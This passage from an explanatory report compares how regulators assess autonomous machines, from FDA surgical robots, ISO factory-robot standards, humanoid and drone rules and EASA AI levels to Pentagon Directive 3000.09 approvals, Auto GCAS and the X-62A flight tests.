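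A plan is much less suitable for increasing a robot's autonomy. The updated device has to keep its intended use and, if it came through 510(k), remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A robot that starts deciding when to cut changes the surgeon's job, and the original clearance contains no evidence about how well surgeons do the new one. A company could describe the change in its plan, but the FDA would have to agree on what test is sufficient before anyone had studied the function in patients.

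California requires new approval of robotaxi software only for listed changes, but the FDA requires a new application for any significant change the plan does not cover. Although the FDA's rule is slower, it prevents a company from treating a new function as a routine update.

### Levels or risk

Yang argued that formal levels would help regulators decide how much scrutiny each robot needs, according to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017). Lee and colleagues add that levels could help define when two robots are similar enough for one to serve as the other's predicate. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which it chose to emphasise that surgeons have direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues object to this term, which poorly describes a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

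A surgical robot's level of autonomy is a bad measure of its danger. A mistake by a Level 3 hair-transplant robot may waste some follicles, while a Level 0 robot operating near a major artery can kill the patient if its arm moves unexpectedly. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure, and Yang and colleagues accept that Level 3 raises different problems in a surgical robot and a home-assistance robot. A rule that required clinical trials from Level 3 upwards would burden the hair-transplant robot and exempt the Level 0 robot.

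*The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, proposes a separate description of each automated function, covering its operating domain, how it can fail, how it hands control back, and who is responsible for supervising it. This is more useful to a reviewer than a single number for the whole robot, and it would also help a surgeon decide whether to switch a function on.

The FDA has started to address autonomy more directly. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reported on new draft guidance in September. *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) announced a two-day workshop, starting on 2 December, on weighing the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. Risk is a better basis than level of autonomy for deciding how much evidence a function needs. A change of level could still be a sign that the old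 evidence no longer fits, because the surgeon has stopped doing something the earlier tests relied on. The FDA could require a manufacturer that moves a function up a level to test how well surgeons supervise it, even when a predicate device exists.

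## Factory robots, humanoids and drones, 2011 to 2026

Factory safety engineers already base the amount of evidence a robot needs on the harm it could do, an approach the FDA is considering for surgical robots. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has no levels of autonomy. It treats an arm that repeats one weld all day the same as an arm that uses a neural network to pick loose parts out of a bin. The standard is voluntary, although in Europe a machine that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the law.

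Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), "addresses the robot as an incomplete machine". Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that adds a gripper, sensors and fences and installs the robot. The same arm might stack foam cushions in one factory and swing sheet steel in another, so nobody can judge the risk until the integrator has decided what the arm will do.

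The integrator lists every task that brings someone near the robot, including cleaning it and clearing jams. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how bad an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. It then removes the hazards it can by design, adds safeguards for the rest and normally signs the declaration of conformity itself.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is a part of the control system that people depend on to avoid injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only performance level b, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company. That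 level allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, ten times as many as level d, which the 2011 edition normally required. The standard now includes a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. A robot's class therefore depends on how much force it can exert, regardless of how sophisticated its software is.

### Keeping people and robots apart

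Many factories keep people away from robots with a fence and a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, described how people and robots could share a space without a fence, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes its content.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot stops before a person enters its space and waits with its motors on, while a monitoring circuit cuts the power if the arm moves. Engineers call this a safety-rated stop because the circuit has to meet a performance level.

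With speed and separation monitoring, the robot may keep moving while people walk about, as long as it can always stop before anyone reaches it. The minimum distance is

distance = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

where *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot takes to stop and *d*ₛ the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for a part of the body that the sensor misses, and *Z* for measurement errors.

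Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual design value. A scanner at ankle height detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so the integrator sets *C* at 1.1 metres. Measurement errors add 0.1 metres. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot, moving at 1 m/s, then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves | Allowances | Minimum distance |
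|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 1.20 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 1.20 m | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 3.1 m |

An integrator with only two metres of clear floor can run the robot slowly or make it slow down in steps as someone approaches.

The remaining method is to let the robot touch people but limit the force. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for 29 points on the body, based partly on the pressure at which volunteers began to feel pain. A robot may press on a hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, and a brief knock may reach twice that. The maximum speed for a knock is

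*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

where *F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of that part of the body, and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With the specification's values and a robot whose moving mass is 10 kg, the limit is about 1.4 m/s for a hand but only 0.6 m/s for a chest, because a hand is light and gets pushed aside. The integrator must also check the pressure, since a sharp gripper can cut someone with very little force.

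### A certified guard around an uncertified controller

These calculations do not depend on how the software chose the robot's movements, so an integrator can let a neural network run the arm even though nobody can certify the network. A separate safety controller, with code simple enough for an assessor to check in full, limits the arm's speed, confines it to its zone and stops it when the scanner detects someone. Automatic collision avoidance in the F-16 protects against a pilot's mistakes in much the same way.

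The guard can only prevent dangers it measures. A robot controlled by a network could pick up a hot casting instead of a cold one and hold it out to a worker without exceeding any limit on speed or distance. The integrator has to deal with that hazard another way, for example by keeping hot castings out of the robot's reach.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to make the safety system more selective. A laser scanner reacts to anything in its zone, so the robot stops for a passing pallet as well as for a person. A manufacturer that wants fewer stops can train a neural network to recognise people, but learned software then performs the safety function, and the argument for leaving that software uncertified no longer applies.

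The guard also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Cutting the power is enough for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes then lock its joints, but a walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut.

### When stopping means falling

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

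which is more than ten times the limit for a knock to the chest calculated above. With a mass of 60 kg it would release about 500 joules. A real humanoid would probably crumple at the knees and land less violently. Still, someone standing at the 1.5-metre minimum distance from the earlier example would be within reach of its head. Adding the robot's height to that distance brings it to 3.2 metres, which removes much of the benefit of a robot that works beside people.

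Alternatively, the robot can crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this takes a second or two, during which it needs power, working joints and its balance software. The software then becomes part of the safety function, and in many new humanoids it is a neural network. If the guard stopped the robot because a knee motor had failed, the crouch may fail too. A manufacturer can add backup batteries and spare sensors, or put the robot on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. Otherwise, the practical solution is to keep people out of range with a fence, as with other industrial robots.

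No published ISO standard covers humanoid robots in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO 25785-1 should fill these gaps for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 the ISO committee was still reviewing a first full draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, says that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

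The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a second part will cover integration. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. This exclusion is difficult to justify by risk, because a remote-controlled humanoid that fell on a bystander would hit just as hard as an autonomous one.

### China's grades for humanoids

In May 2025 the China Institute of Electronics released a standard that grades humanoid robots on five levels of intelligence, L1 to L5. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) reports that it borrows from the grading of automated driving. The standard covers four kinds of ability: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, physical performance, and collaboration with people and other machines. It has 22 primary indicators, a general safety baseline,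 and examples of suitable uses for each kind of robot.

The Chinese grades resemble SAE's levels mostly in their numbering. Unlike an SAE level, a Chinese grade describes how capable the robot is, so in principle a laboratory can measure it. The grade can help a buyer who wants to know whether a robot can sort parcels, but it doesn't cover what a safety inspector needs to know, such as how the robot falls and whom it could fall on. A more capable robot may well work closer to people. The standard is voluntary because it comes from an industry association, and companies can use it to benchmark their products and declare what they can do.

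The Chinese government released a national plan for humanoid standards in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including common methods for grading capability. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) also describes a programme, launched in June, to have humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 of them. Chinese factories may therefore have years of experience with humanoids before the ISO standard appears, and records of the robots' falls would help the people writing it.

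### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will govern machines new to the EU market, including imported second-hand ones. It is law, unlike the ISO standards. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can assess most machines themselves but must use an independent body for six categories. In the European Parliament's list of these categories, four cover machines with familiar mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts.

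The other two concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the duty applies "in respect only of those systems", so the independent body does not have to assess the whole machine.

Manufacturers have a strong reason to put a conventional guard around a learned controller, because they can then avoid a compulsory outside assessment. An independent body has to examine a neural network that decides whether the object in the robot's path is a person. If the network only picks the parts and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm, the network does not ensure a safety function, so this requirement does not apply.

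A humanoid is harder to classify. Its learned balance software is meant to make it walk, which is not a safety function. But if the manufacturer's safe stop is a controlled crouch, the same software keeps the robot from falling on someone, and it would be difficult to argue that it plays no part in safety. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers only software that goes on learning after the sale, or also a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze, which is what most robots contain.

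Annex III of the regulation, which lists the essential safety requirements, has further rules for self-evolving control systems. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must allow people to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment any changes in behaviour they can foresee when they sell the machine. The limit on movement space is the easiest of these requirements to meet, because a conventional safety controller can enforce it.

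The EU has amended the regulation several times since 2023. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a correction in July 2023 moved the start date from 14 to 20 January 2027. A 2024 amendment lets a member state authorise crisis-relevant machines during an official market emergency before the independent body has finished its assessment.

The most important change came on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. Until then, a machine with a learned safety function had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the omnibus, most of those high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must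 apply by 2 August 2028.

For about 18 months, manufacturers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation without knowing the final AI requirements. In the meantime, they may rely on any existing standards written for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. Replacing two assessments with one is a sensible simplification, but how much protection it gives depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

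### Grading a drone flight

Aviation authorities have gone further than factories in turning risk into a number. JARUS, an international group of these authorities, set out a method in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) that gives each drone operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the method in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which makes it an accepted route to a permit, though not the only one. The method applies to the EU's "specific" category, which falls between low-risk flights that need no permit and flights as risky as those of crewed aircraft.

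The targets come from crewed aviation. A drone operation should kill fewer than one uninvolved person on the ground per million flight hours. It should have fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line with a drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 m/s. It will fly far beyond the pilot's sight, 120 metres above farmland with at most 30 people per square kilometre.

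The company first draws the volume the drone should stay in, with a margin for recovering from small problems. It then adds a ground risk buffer around that volume, where the drone should come down if the company loses control of it. If the engine stopped at full speed and a height of 120 metres, the drone would land about 150 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute descending at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, it would drift about 190 metres. A parachute softens the impact but may therefore require a wider buffer.

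The drone's size, its speed and the population density below it then determine the ground risk class, which here is 4. A parachute lowers the class to 3 if there is good enough evidence that it works. The air risk class runs from a to d and depends on the airspace. Low flight over countryside, away from airports and outside controlled airspace, is class b. The drone still needs some way to avoid other aircraft, such as a receiver that picks up their signals.

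A table combines the ground and air classes to give the SAIL. DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology* gives the table's first row, where a ground class of 2 or less results in SAIL I, II, IV or VI for air classes a, b, c and d respectively. The power-line flight has ground class 3 and air class b, so it is SAIL II. Flying the same drone with the same parachute elsewhere requires much more evidence.

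| Route | Ground class, with parachute | Air class | SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 30 people per km² | 3 | b | II | Designer's own statement |
| Town, 3,000 per km² | 5 | c | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| City, 8,000 per km² | 6 | c | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Farmland beside a major airport | 3 | d | VI | Type certificate from EASA |

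The SAIL also determines how thoroughly the company must show that it meets 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. EASA rates each measure on how well it reduces the risk and on how certain that reduction is, then uses the lower rating. At low assurance, the company declares that it has met an objective. At medium assurance, it normally supplies evidence with the declaration, and at high assurance, the authority or a body it designates verifies the result. EUROCAE's *ED-336 Guidelines for SAIL II application of SORA* (2025) explains that safety at the two lowest SAIL levels rests mainly on planning and procedures.

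Each level sets a maximum rate of losing control of the drone, and that rate falls tenfold from one level to the next. SAIL II allows about one loss of control per 100 flight hours and SAIL IV one per 10,000. At SAIL II, the drone meets the target for deaths on the ground only if fewer than one loss of control in 10,000 kills someone, which is why the method limits that level to places with few people. By the calculation RAND used for road miles, a company would need to fly 300 hours without losing control to support the SAIL II rate at 95 per cent confidence. SAIL IV would require 30,000 hours, or about a year for ten drones flying eight hours a day. SAIL VI would require three million hours, too many for anyone to demonstrate the rate this way.

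The company also has to show that the drone will not fly off into the surrounding area. It might fit a device, separate from the autopilot, that stops the motors when the drone crosses a boundary. This device serves the same purpose as the factory engineer's guard, and it lets the company use an uncertified autopilot. The drone falls when its motors stop, as a humanoid would, but the company has already chosen where it may fall and checked that few people are there.

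### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

The SAIL assigned under SORA does not depend on how much of the flying the pilot does. EASA notes that the remote pilot of a highly automated drone may have no way to intervene. For artificial intelligence in aviation generally, however, the agency has a scale based on how work is divided between people and machines.

EASA (2026), a paper for a September meeting of aviation authorities, describes four levels. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user. The table applies the other three to a camera system that recognises runways.

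| EASA level | What the system does | Main assurance work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Highlights the runway for the pilot, who flies the approach | Evidence about training data and performance, tests of robustness, explanations a pilot can use, ethical assessment |
| 2, human-AI teaming | Flies the approach while the pilot oversees it | The same, plus evidence that alerts, override and pilot training work in practice |
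| 3, advanced automation | Lands with the pilot on the ground, or with nobody involved | Still under discussion, including who is responsible for the system's decisions |

This differs from the certification of ordinary aviation software mainly in the evidence required about data. If a network's training examples contain no snow-covered runways, the system may miss one even if its code is flawless. The developer therefore has to define the operating conditions, show that the data represents them, and test the trained network on data it has not processed before.

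According to EASA, a Level 2 system makes decisions automatically while a person oversees it, which calls for new guidance on human factors. In its September paper, the agency warns that putting someone in the loop is not enough and asks whether that person can realistically fulfil the role when something goes wrong. Regular training for failures should at least make pilots better supervisors than the drivers in Victor's experiment.

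EASA does not yet have a binding set of rules for each level. It published guidance for Level 1 in 2021, and by 2023 was applying it to individual certification projects through special conditions written for each one. It extended the guidance to Level 2 in March 2024 and published its first formal proposal for rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, but EASA's September summary of its work lists only the first. EASA (2026) took comments on further draft guidance, for Level 3, until 12 August.

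### Evidence for the risk or for the independence

The case for scaling evidence to risk is much the same in aviation as in surgery. An assistant that directs an airline crew to the wrong runway may be only Level 1, but it could contribute to hundreds of deaths. A drone that inspects a power line with nobody controlling it would be Level 3 if it relied on AI, but the worst likely outcome is a wrecked drone in a field.

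Risk classes also let operators lower their burden by reducing risk. The power-line company can choose an emptier route, and a factory can slow its robot. Adding a supervisor lowers a machine's level of autonomy but may not reduce the risk.

As with a surgical robot, though, a change in who does the work can make old evidence irrelevant. If the power-line company replaces its remote pilot with software, the flight remains at SAIL II, but the company now has to show that the software can recognise ice on the wings or a misleading satellite signal. An authority should therefore decide how much evidence to demand based on the risk, and which claims that evidence has to support based on how the work is divided between people and software.

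EU drone rules already use both independence and risk to some extent. A drone that allows no pilot intervention cannot fly in the category that needs no permit, so independence helps determine whether a company has to apply for one. SORA then sets the evidence required according to the risk. EASA's September paper similarly proposes scaling the effort for AI to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. If somebody fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may need no qualification of its own.

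Reliance is a better measure than a level of autonomy because it accounts for the other safeguards. A neural network that picks parts behind a laser scanner may act entirely by itself, yet nobody relies on it to avoid hitting people. It is hard to decide which safeguards deserve credit. An assessor can test a scanner by walking into its zone, but a pilot who has watched hundreds of good automatic landings is a much less certain check on the next one. Before authorities accept less evidence about the software, they should ask for evidence that the pilot would notice a bad landing in time.

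## Approving and testing autonomous weapons and combat aircraft, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon's approval process for weapons starts from who chooses the target, whereas aviation authorities decide how much evidence a drone needs mainly by how much harm it could do. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen goes through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons.

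Officials called the 2023 version of the directive a clarification, and Kahn (2023) agreed in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes disarmament, thought it seemed designed to make autonomous weapons easier to field. Both may be right, since a clear procedure is easier to complete than an unclear one. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the policy, said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

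### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Under the directive, a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People can exercise that judgment before the launch, so they don't have to approve each shot. For example, a commander does so by sending a weapon to a particular area for half an hour, knowing what is there and what the weapon will attack.

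The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", but some of its other requirements help show what the word means. The controls must show a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs. The service that owns the weapon must certify its operators' training. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. That limit is the directive's closest equivalent to a car's operating domain, except that a commander can set a new one for each mission.

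### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Road users rarely try to fool an automated car, but an enemy will put out decoys, jam signals and hide launchers under nets. Testers therefore have to show that a weapon works as expected against realistic countermeasures. This applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever process the Pentagon uses to buy them.

The Department of Defense defines failure to include operator error, enemy decoys and situations nobody anticipated, so a missile that hits a decoy has failed even if its code ran as written. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an "acceptable" level while still carrying out the mission.

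The directive gives no figure for that level and leaves the Pentagon's research and engineering office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Any demanding threshold would be hard to demonstrate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 3,000 realistic engagements with no errors, by the calculation RAND used for road miles. No programme is likely to fire 3,000 missiles in tests, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation.

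After the first round of operational testing, testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. They also look for new operating states. A loitering munition might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If an update adds a fifth, testers study how the weapon behaves in it. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it go from tracking to attacking without an order, the whole system may need another operational test.

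This is a sensible way to decide which updates matter when engineers have written the states into ordinary code. It is less helpful with a retrained neural network, because the weapon may start to classify different objects as tanks while its states stay the same. The Department of Defense also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI weapons with new data. Fast corrections are valuable in a war, but each one needs testing.

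### The two senior reviews

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | Design allows for it | Demonstrations confirm it, including training and controls |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action |
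| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
| Monitoring in use | No separate check | A system exists to detect changes in conditions, data or use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, officials can verify only designs and plans, but changing the weapon still costs little. By the second, they have test evidence, but the military service wants its weapon and has already paid for much of it.

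A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. California gives robotaxi companies a list of changes that need fresh approval, such as raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. The Pentagon has no such figures, and the service that wants the modification will probably be the first to judge whether it is substantial, although it can ask a working group of policy, legal, testing and AI staff for advice.

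The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver after troops have begun using the weapon.

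### Why some defensive weapons are exempt

The Department of Defense exempts four groups from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard
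- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Materiel means military equipment, including aircraft and ships. The main argument for exempting weapons used in close defence is that a crew doesn't have time to approve each shot separately if, for example, 20 missiles approach its ship. These weapons also have a narrow task, which is to fire at fast objects heading for a known place, and armed forces had used them for decades before the directive existed.

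Limiting these weapons to "materiel" targets protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. Patriot, a weapon of this kind, killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, because delay there risks equipment rather than lives. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and acquisition rules should require staff to document why the exemption applies.

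### A loitering munition gains an autonomous mode

Suppose the US Army has a loitering munition that attacks only vehicles its operator picks from the video. Jamming keeps cutting its link to the operator, so the Army proposes a new mode in which the munition responds to a lost link by searching a set area for mobile air-defence launchers and attacking any it finds.

The directive's flow chart begins with two exemptions, one for weapons covered by an earlier senior approval and one for weapons that will only ever be semi-autonomous. The munition qualifies for neither, because the original version never needed a senior review and the new mode makes it autonomous, however rarely crews use it. It also fails to qualify for the other three exemptions, because it does not defend people or uncrewed vehicles and is not limited to non-lethal force. It therefore needs both reviews.

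Before development, the Army would have to explain how a commander sets the search area and time limit, and how the software distinguishes a launcher from a fuel lorry. If time runs out, the munition has to break off without operator input because the link is lost, perhaps by disarming and coming down on empty ground. Before fielding, the Army would need results from tests with decoys, jamming, camouflage and civilian lorries.

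Small changes to the proposal alter the outcome.

| Proposed mode | New senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds launchers and waits for the operator to choose one | No | Still semi-autonomous |
| Attacks launchers after losing its link | Yes | Autonomous and not exempt |
| Intercepts drones attacking an occupied base while an operator can stop it | No | Supervised defence against materiel |
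| Approved launcher-hunting mode, with a minor software fix | Probably not | Earlier approval still covers it |
| Approved launcher-hunting mode, extended to troop carriers | Almost certainly | Different targets |

A programme manager in a hurry has a reason to choose the version with an approval button, because it avoids the senior reviews even if the operator has only a few seconds to look at each launcher. Similarly, a car maker may prefer to call a capable system Level 2.

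### More test guidance and fewer testers

The directive requires the services to test rigorously but gives little detail on how. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook on testing them during development in February 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divides the work into tests of the AI model, the model inside the larger system, people working with that system, and the whole in realistic operations.

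For the loitering munition, testers would first run the recognition software on images that the developers had not used in training. They would then install the software in the munition and check whether vibration or a hot processor makes it perform worse. Next, they would watch soldiers set the search area and check whether the soldiers understand what the munition will do after it loses the link. Finally, they would run a field exercise against a team playing the enemy.

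Software can do well at the first stage and still choose many wrong targets. Suppose it classifies 99 per cent of images correctly, and the munition flies over 500 vehicles, five of them launchers. It will probably find all five, but it will also mistake about five of the other 495 for launchers, so about half of its targets will be wrong. Testers can discover this only if they know what the munition will fly over, which is why the later stages matter.

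The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent official whose post Congress created in 1983, is responsible for much of this testing. The office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes and, after the first operational tests, decides which changes need retesting. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

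The cuts left the directive's testing requirements in place, but fewer people outside the services are now available to enforce them. The services have their own test organisations, so testing continues, but with a weaker check on a service that wants to field its weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

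A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that monitoring after fielding also needs attention. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all are weapons. But officials must verify monitoring before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, and it is hard to add late.

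### Britain's JSP 936 and legal reviews

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is binding inside the ministry but is not law. It covers AI throughout defence, from logistics software to weapons, and requires teams to assess ethical as well as technical risks over a system's whole life. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this, and riskier projects need higher-level approval.

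The British rules therefore apply to any system that uses AI, while the American senior reviews depend on whether a weapon selects and engages targets, whatever technology it uses. Software that recommends targets to a human commander clearly falls under JSP 936 but may never reach an American senior review. A simple radar-controlled gun with no machine learning could need that review but fall outside JSP 936. The British approach covers more of the steps leading to a strike, but it also spreads reviewers across many projects that could not hurt anyone.

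Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review new weapons. Military lawyers ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific military target. The United States has not joined that treaty but requires legal reviews as a matter of policy.

Lawyers need test results to review the launcher-hunting munition, whereas they need to know little about a rifle's error rate. A weapon that often mistakes fuel lorries for launchers may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful near a town. A software update can change whether the weapon is lawful, so a legal review should specify the software version and conditions it covers.

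### Auto GCAS: automation that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 when it is about to hit the ground, has a better public record than any autonomous weapon. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived at supersonic speed until the system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive.

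The designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and would have switched off a system that often interrupted them. The system therefore acts only when a pilot who was still in control would already have pulled up.

False alarms have to be rare because the system is seldom needed. Twelve saves in about eight years is 1.5 a year. If the fleet flies 200,000 hours a year, that is roughly one save every 130,000 hours. One false alarm every 10,000 hours would therefore interrupt pilots about 13 times for every aircraft saved. Testers spent much of their effort on low flights over mountains and other manoeuvres that might set the system off needlessly.

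Air combat software is harder to judge than software that stops an aircraft from hitting the ground. An aircraft about to hit a mountain should almost always pull up, and everyone can agree afterwards on whether it needed to. It is less clear which target a weapon should choose, or whether it chose correctly. An enemy can also adapt to a weapon that holds fire until it is sure, and exploit that caution.

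### Machine learning in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Machine-learning software first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, at up to 1,200 mph and within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. Nobody fired weapons, and officials did not announce who won.

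The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. A certifier who required a long record for each software version could not have approved this. The team could work this quickly because the learned software did not have final control. Two safety pilots were on board, and a separate layer of conventional software could disconnect the experimental code if it exceeded set limits. A factory robot with an uncertified controller behind a certified guard uses the same arrangement.

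DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, software that needed a pilot to take over on one flight in eight would have had about a 6 per cent chance of completing them all without a takeover. The evidence is weaker still because the software kept changing, and no single version flew most of the flights.

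The tests are better evidence for the method, because they show that engineers can test learned software close to another aircraft, correct it and fly again, provided something they trust can stop the software. That result would not necessarily hold without the pilots, who were part of what made the flights acceptably safe.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force plans to fly jets without cockpits, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones. General Atomics' aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October.

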